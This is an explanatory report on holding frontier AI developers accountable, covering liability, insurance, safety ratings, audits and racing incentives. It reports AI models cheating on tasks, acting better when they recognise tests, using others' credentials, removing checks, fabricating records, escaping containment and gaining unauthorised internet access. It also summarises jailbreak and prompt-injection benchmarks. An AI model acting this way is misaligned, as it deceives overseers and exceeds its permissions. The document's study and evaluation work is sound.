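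The European Union's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. The rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under them and OpenAI had not put the models on the market. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

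Courts can make an AI developer pay a lot when it is clear who was harmed and how much they are owed. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted it. The authors were outsiders too, but copyright law sets damages for each work, so they did not have to prove how much money each copy had cost them.

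Nuisance cases can take much longer. A case over lead paint in California homes began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million. If California's case against OpenAI took as long, it would end in 2045. The state is also asking for a court order, which could come much sooner than a final judgment.

### Why insurers are cautious

Insurance could make developers pay for risk in advance if insurers charged careless developers more. But many insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Some specialist insurers do cover mistakes by AI agents, and at least one first checks the customer's system against a safety standard.

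One reason for this caution is that many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, claims will average about $100 million a year and almost never exceed $140 million. If instead all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion at once. That may bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay the independent claims.

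Nuclear operators solved part of this problem by insuring each other's plants, but frontier AI developers have no comparable arrangement. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the lack of such an arrangement makes that warning plausible. Insurers also can't use premiums to put much pressure on developers over losses they can't cover.

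### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis also use AI that can hurt strangers, but their developers have faced consequences much sooner. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Officials complained that Cruise had not at first told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

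The pedestrian was not a customer, so passengers' choices had little to do with this outcome. Cruise lost its business mainly because it needed a state permit and its regulator no longer trusted it. The business was also losing a lot of money, which made it easier for General Motors to give it up.

Cruise's rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded. It publishes regular comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. In 2025 its researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an interest in these results, but companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check many of them.

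Waymo's study covers tens of millions of miles, enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but deaths are too rare for it to show whether Waymo's cars prevent them. US roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance in the study.

The most important difference from frontier AI is that Cruise needed a permit to operate its cars, while OpenAI did not need one to run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. California could take Cruise's cars off the road in three weeks, but four months after the breach, the state had to ask a judge to restrain OpenAI.

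## Safety tests and ratings for AI models

A business choosing between AI models in late 2026 can look up several public safety scores. Some grade companies' policies, while others measure how well a model resists attack or how often it cheats. None estimates how likely a model is to cause serious harm, whereas a crash-test rating estimates how likely a serious injury is in one kind of crash.

### Grades for companies

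The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents, test results and answers to a questionnaire. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The final score is the average of their grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

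| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not included | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. Z.ai finished just ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's letter grade was as good or better in all six areas. The gap between Anthropic and the bottom three is much too large to come from rounding. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, meaning its plans for preventing a catastrophe for humanity.

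The grades describe how a company manages risk, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Similarly, a car buyer would learn something from a grade for Volvo's engineering policies but would still want crash test results for the S60.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is even less like a crash test, because it measures only what companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. A company can get full marks for openly describing a dangerous practice, but outsiders need such disclosures before they can judge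 anything else.

### Scores for models

The nearest thing to a crash-test programme is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It runs new models through up to 17 tests and publishes the results model by model. Three of the tests show how much they differ in subject:

- **Misuse** measures how often an attacker can get help with chemical or biological weapons from a model that should refuse. Attackers do this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
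- **Prompt injection** measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, email or file it is reading.
- **Reward hacking** measures how often a model cheats to complete an ordinary task.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between models. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. A developer can score well on one test and poorly on another. Google made the model that best resisted hidden instructions, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

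A low failure rate can also make a model seem safer than it is. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban their accounts, but Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

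*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, handles repeated attempts better by estimating their cost. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined the parts automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then calculated how much an attacker using its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

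FAR.AI needed $58 to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every field tested, for Grok 4.5, and $24 to find one that worked for hacking alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

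The industry group MLCommons takes a third approach. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes scoring each system twice by the same criteria, once normally and once under attack. If a system responds safely to 95 percent of requests normally and 70 percent under attack, the 25-point drop shows how fragile its safeguards are.

Developers also publish safety results, but FAR.AI complains that they usually compare a new model with their own previous one. That shows whether the model has improved, but not whether it is safer than a rival's. One exception came in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of questions in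 a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Each company chose its own tests, so neither set of results was a neutral ranking.

Government institutes have more expertise and less to sell, but they rarely publish comparisons. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) explains that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American models through voluntary agreements with developers. A comparison CAISI published in autumn 2025 found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek because the company's models are open. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win customers abroad, so its choice of subject was not neutral,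 even if the measurements were sound.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it was of little use to buyers because the institute did not name the models.

### Have the scores changed anything?

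The clearest effect has been on disclosure. For the second edition of their index, in 2024, Stanford's researchers asked developers to report on themselves. Each developer revealed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. It fell to about 40 in the next edition. Stanford had changed the questions and added companies that disclose little, so the fall doesn't prove that developers became more secretive, but the earlier gain clearly did not lead them to compete steadily on disclosure.

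There is less evidence that the AI Safety Index has changed what companies do. Only Meta's grade improved in the Summer 2026 edition, and the institute credits Meta with publishing a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which suggests that the law had more influence than the grades.

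In the same period, the index recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The same four companies hold the top four places in the index, so the grades were evidently not enough to prevent the retreat, though the companies might have retreated further without the index.

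Companies can also ignore the index's questionnaire. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the previous edition had answered it. In summer 2026, five of nine did. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, says Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not reply.

The scores for individual models are too recent to have a track record. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top", and FAR.AI argues that the weaker developers could catch up by copying defences their rivals already use. No study has yet shown that any of these scores led a buyer to choose a different model.

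### Why an AI test is harder than a crash test

A crash test measures a physical outcome that everyone wants to avoid. People disagree much more about what a safe AI model should do. When Hugging Face needed help analysing an attack on its own systems, the safeguards of several closed models blocked its requests. A safety test could count those refusals as successes or failures, depending on whether it rewards refusing or being useful.

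Experts don't agree on how to measure even the dangers that everyone recognizes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Mistral, which ranked last in the AI Safety Index, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral has an interest in saying this, but it also has a point, since the developer of an open model can't supervise its use the way OpenAI or Anthropic can.

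Testers also have less freedom with AI models than with cars. The US government can crash any car it buys from a dealer, and a tester can likewise pay for access to a released AI model. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that trying to make a model produce harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection companies offer to people who report security flaws often excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who agree to confidentiality terms may be unable to publish what they find. Both writers have faced this problem themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have an interest in better terms for testers.

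Testers depend on developers most for access to the models that may be most dangerous. Outsiders could not have bought access to the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face, and they cannot easily build similar models to study. Hatheway writes that private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that academics often depend on corporate partners for access to it.

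An AI model's rating also goes out of date much sooner than a car's. The Volvo S60's small overlap rating applied to eight model years. FAR.AI published its results for four models at the end of July 2026, and by early December all four developers had newer models in Gray Swan's tracker. One model's result may not apply to closely related models either. Gray Swan dates two versions of Google's Gemini 4 less than a week apart in November. One cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and the other in 8 percent.

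A model's behaviour also depends on how it is deployed. One customer may use a model to answer questions in a chat window, while another uses the same model to control company software alongside other AI agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to a group of agents, adds sources of variation at each step, which she called "a mess".

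Perhaps the biggest weakness is that nobody can check most AI scores against real harm, the way researchers checked crash-test grades against road deaths. There is no record of the injuries each AI model has caused, and everyone hopes there will never be enough cases involving biological weapons to compile one. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

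### Models that recognise a test

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make a car behave differently in a laboratory. Tests often contain odd details that models can learn to spot, such as invented data or an obstacle that looks too convenient. Bengio and colleagues list models' ability to recognise tests among the main reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder, and warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

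Some models behave better when they know they are being tested. In November 2026, LessWrong contributor peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a sentence in the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

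Suppose a rival model takes the shortcut in 20 percent of runs, whether or not it recognises the test. A rating based on a recognisable test would rank Fable 5.2 above the rival, because Fable 5.2 would take the shortcut in 7 percent of runs. But Fable 5.2 would be the worse choice in ordinary use, where it would take the shortcut in 34 percent of runs.

Safety tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respected a warning it came across. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*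 (2026).

The models' scores depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, probably because ignoring a suspicious warning then looked like the right answer. The researchers confirmed this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false one lowered its score substantially.

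A tester can't fix this by adding the same correction to every score. If two models each succeed in half of their test runs, but their real success rates are 10 and 37 points higher, at 60 and 87 percent, they would still get the same rating. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test situations to real ones only approximately and studied only six models, but their study is one of the few attempts to check an AI safety score against what happens outside the test.

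According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better than the last at recognising when it is being tested, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

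OpenAI therefore also monitors its models in training and real use, and gives other AI systems large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These searches found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking them, and made up records without telling the user. These methods are harder for a model to anticipate than a fixed set of questions. But they rely on private logs and internal systems, so a rating based on them needs even more cooperation from the developer.

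### When a test stops separating models

FAR.AI's leaderboard can no longer rank its two best models, because neither failed within the range of the test. US star ratings once saturated at the top in the same way. FAR.AI warns that its result is "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because it tried only a sample of possible attacks.

A saturated AI test can also become useful again without any change to the model, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. A safeguard that stopped every known attack in July may fail against a new one in December, whereas a car roof that withstands four times the car's weight will go on doing so. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. In the latest one, which ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8 percent succeeded.

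Testers also have to decide how much to reveal about their tests. IIHS and Euro NCAP can publish their methods in detail because a carmaker that strengthens a car for a known crash also makes it safer in similar real ones. An AI developer that trains a model on known test questions may teach it only those answers. Gray Swan therefore keeps its questions private, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good.

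Saturation is more worrying in tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out the steps of a cyberattack, than in crash tests, where high scores mean safer cars. When models fail, the developer can reasonably argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. Once models pass nearly everything, the test no longer supports that argument and can't show how much further their abilities go, which leaves everybody less sure of the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

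### Who could check the developers?

Aviation rules require makers of flight software to keep records that regulators can audit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with frontier AI, where checking safety claims is largely up to developers and the evaluators they hire. The incidents of 2026 led developers and governments to propose several kinds of outside check.

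In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and give them access like an employee's. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that their terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

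Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In October METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally see as much of a developer's code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than that. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest as a critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of these limits are stated in announcements by the organisations involved in the assessments.

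Some limits on access are reasonable, since an evaluator with full access could leak what they see. But scores are hard to compare when evaluators work under different terms and for different lengths of time. The pledges are also voluntary, so a developer could narrow or end access after an unwelcome report.

More access will not help much if evaluators lack time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. The public still learned far more than it would have without the investigation, but the investigation was closer to an accident inquiry than to a rating.

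The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is also voluntary, includes more companies. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it alongside President Donald Trump. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A promise to hire an evaluator doesn't settle which tests the evaluator will run or how much the public will learn. A company that picks and pays its own evaluator can also favour a lenient one. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

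Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a legally required audit can't be canceled by a developer when competition becomes fiercer. But the requirement doesn't automatically produce a rating. If auditors check whether each company has followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass as easily as one with a strong framework. Buyers could compare the results only if auditors ran the same tests on every model and published the scores.

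Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a financial reason to seek it because it gave some protection against lawsuits. However, competing certifiers might have attracted customers by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with the state from January 2027 and follow rules on independence. A public list of auditors would help people judge who had done an audit, but it would not show how models compared.

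Public bodies could also refuse to buy models that fall below a minimum standard for safeguards, as FAR.AI suggests. FAR.AI has drawn up such a standard entirely from defences that some developers already use. Test scores would then directly affect sales without a new law for the whole industry. This might also work better than relying on business customers, because governments have a reason to care about attacks on people who never bought the model.

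## The reward for being first in AI

Airbus launched its re-engined jet eight months before Boeing did, and Boeing still sold thousands of 737 MAXs. Carmakers can also fall behind for a few years and win buyers back. But many people in frontier AI expect that the first developer to build a much more capable system will gain most of the profits and perhaps a lasting lead. They often call this system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A developer that expects such a large reward for being first could worry far more about spending three more months on testing than about getting a bad safety score.

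### Why a small lead might grow

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead could reinforce itself. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. Customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. A developer with the best model can also use it to help program the next one, and so improve faster than its rivals. This last effect seems the most likely to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

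Releasing first isn't always an advantage. In one model, two firms each decide whether to release a new technology now or test it first. A firm that releases alone wins a larger share of the market, but if the two technologies are similar, its rival learns from the release whether its own technology is safe. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to take the risk. Competition can make firms release too early or too late, depending on how risky the technology is, how much the first firm gains, and how much private testing reveals.

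*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that investors had valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, Anthropic at about 30 times and xAI at about 800 times. These valuations show that investors expected the market to grow enormously, but not that they expected one company to win the whole market.

### What the cost of delay does to a safety budget

In the earlier example, a firm that paid for all the harm from a possible $1 billion failure spent $23.0 million on safety and left a 1 percent chance of failure. That calculation left out the cost of arriving late. Suppose being first is worth $40 billion more than being second, and each $1 million of safety work lowers the firm's chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points. Each $1 million then costs the firm another $4 million in expected lost prize, so it chooses *x* to minimise

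*x* + 4*x* + 1,000 × 0.10 × *e*^(−*x*/10)

The firm now stops spending when another $1 million would reduce expected harm by only $5 million. It therefore spends $6.9 million (*x* = 10 × ln 2), and the chance of failure rises to 5 percent. The race has the same effect as cutting the firm's share of the harm to one fifth. A firm that pays for only a fifth of the harm and also faces this cost of delay spends nothing.

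The best amount for society is still $23.0 million if the prize that one firm loses goes to another. A rule that makes every firm do the same safety work would also remove most of the $4 million cost, because no firm would fall behind.

The gap between first and second place matters more here than the size of the market. If being first were worth only $10 billion more than being second, each $1 million of safety work would cost the firm $1 million of that prize. The firm would spend $16.1 million on safety, leaving a 2 percent chance of failure.

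### Why more firms can make a race riskier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whoever causes it. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

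A much simpler race with invented numbers shows why. Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a $100 billion prize, and a catastrophe is as bad for each firm's owners as losing $400 billion. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the winner spent its whole budget on speed, and falls in proportion if it spent less.

A firm benefits from its own safety spending only if it wins, which happens half the time with two firms but a fifth of the time with five. Extra speed also gains it less when it has more rivals, but this benefit shrinks more slowly. No firm wants to change its budget once the chance of catastrophe, *d*, satisfies

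(*n* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *d*) = 5 × *d*

The left side reflects the gain from a little more speed and the right side the loss from a little less safety. The 5 appears because a winner that causes a catastrophe loses the $100 billion prize as well as the $400 billion.

| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 percent | 9.1 percent | $9 billion gain |
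| 3 | 59 percent | 11.8 percent | $18 billion loss |
| 5 | 69 percent | 13.8 percent | $38 billion loss |

When three or more firms compete, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits alone doesn't escape the danger. If one of three firms leaves, the other two still create a 9.1 percent risk, which costs the firm that left an average of $36 billion, more than it would lose by staying in the race.

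Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a similar critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than this number, but when there are more, they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number depends on how large the prize and the danger are, so a government can't use the model to determine how many AI developers are too many.

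*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more extreme conclusion that the threat of even an enormous catastrophe would not make firms delay releasing AGI. In its model, a catastrophe harms a firm equally whether the firm wins or loses the race, so the threat doesn't affect when it releases AGI. In the simple race above, firms are more careful when the potential catastrophe is worse, because each can make its own system safer. The extreme result applies best to a developer that thinks a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous as its own.

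Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the NBER model. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. The likely reason is that firms care when AGI arrives. Firms that expect to gain from AGI value speed partly because it brings the gain sooner. If they all have ample resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can put more into safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI spend less on speed than they otherwise would, because they want to delay it. If they all have ample resources, none of them can delay it by much, so each puts more into winning.

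Limits on computing power are therefore risky when there are few developers, because they could reduce safety work as well as speed. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. Both the argument and the policy depend on the model's assumption that resources are fixed. The results could differ if a new developer brings its own money and safety researchers, or if fewer competitors attract less investment.

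### Why more rivals can also make it safer

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, a single developer takes no unnecessary risk, two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes the firms more careful.

Each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but a catastrophe happens if any firm goes past a limit that nobody knows in advance. The least careful firm therefore sets the risk for everyone. A firm that is more careful than its rivals weakens its own product without reducing that risk, so all the firms end up loosening their restrictions as far as the least careful firm wants to.

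If the risk rises steadily as firms loosen their restrictions, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

1 / (1 + [*N*² / (*N* − 1)] × [(1 + *π*/*N*) / (*απ*)])

where *N* is the number of firms, *π* is the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and *α* is how decisive a stronger product is. Suppose *π* is 0.1, so the prize is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. If *α* is 1, a product that is twice as strong is twice as likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.3 percent with two firms, 1.5 percent with five and 0.9 percent with ten.

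A more decisive contest is much more dangerous. If *α* is 30, a product that is 10 percent stronger beats a single rival about 95 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe with two firms is 42 percent. With more than two firms and a high *α*, the formula understates the risk because it only accounts for whether a firm would gain from a small change, and the firm may still gain from a large one. The firms could also end up in a worse outcome than the formula gives, because once everyone else has dropped all restrictions, no firm gains by keeping its own.

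The two models differ mainly in who can cause the catastrophe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the NBER model as an extension of a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Polborn explains that only the winner's safety choices matter in that race. A firm with many rivals will probably lose such a race, so its safety spending will probably make no difference. In Polborn's 2025 model, a firm that becomes the most reckless raises the risk for everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins. Having more rivals doesn't reduce that danger to the firm, but it makes a small advantage less likely to win the prize.

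The Hugging Face breach fits Polborn's assumption better, since experimental models caused it before OpenAI had won anything. But his model also leaves out the risk of an accident at each additional firm. If five firms each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and their risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is 59 percent.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include independent risks of this kind. They study the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. In their main example, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, but better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

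Suppose a firm has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, then buys four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. Performance doubles. If that makes safety only about 1.4 times as hard, the chance rises to 93 percent. If it makes safety four times as hard, the chance falls to 82 percent. Making computing power more expensive therefore improves safety only if the safety tax, meaning how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, is high.

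Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one firm can make disaster as unlikely as the sponsor wants, because rivals can't catch up and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by helping a weaker firm catch up, which makes the race closer. Even subsidising a firm that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety. Simply backing the most careful developer may therefore not make AI safer, although the model assumes that firms can't enter or leave the race.

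### Stopping together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement is so hard.

In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has built, but the risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground for a long time, so both may race until disaster strikes.

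Trust matters as well as monitoring. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely never to stop, the race always ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or never stop. Faster monitoring can make an immediate joint stop harder, because each firm is tempted to wait briefly to see the other stop first.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The developers' written policies now refer to each other. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to disclose the change publicly.

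Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework. It had originally promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version no longer required a pause if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that stopping would not help anyone if rivals kept going.

This is some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company best known for caution gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It is weaker evidence about safety itself, since nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise when it became expensive.

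In the NBER model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower makes its rivals slow down too, so dropping that commitment could speed up the whole industry. But a policy that a company can rewrite whenever it wants was probably never convincing enough to slow rivals down.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training twice later in 2026, which at first looks like evidence against the race. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), it paused again in late September, saying that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

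Both pauses followed incidents. OpenAI announced the second after a research model had gained unauthorised internet access, and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. A company in that position has reasons to stop even if it cares only about winning, because it can't rely on its own systems and more incidents would bring more lawsuits. The pauses are still evidence against the most extreme race models, in which no danger is large enough to slow anyone down.

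The pauses were also short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, less than a week after the September announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The company later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but there is no public figure for how much. Its sales kept growing strongly that quarter, but those were sales of finished models, and slower training would affect sales only months later.

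OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was a sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it may have been ordinary quality control, since business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. The loss of one version did not delay the series for long, as Gray Swan was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

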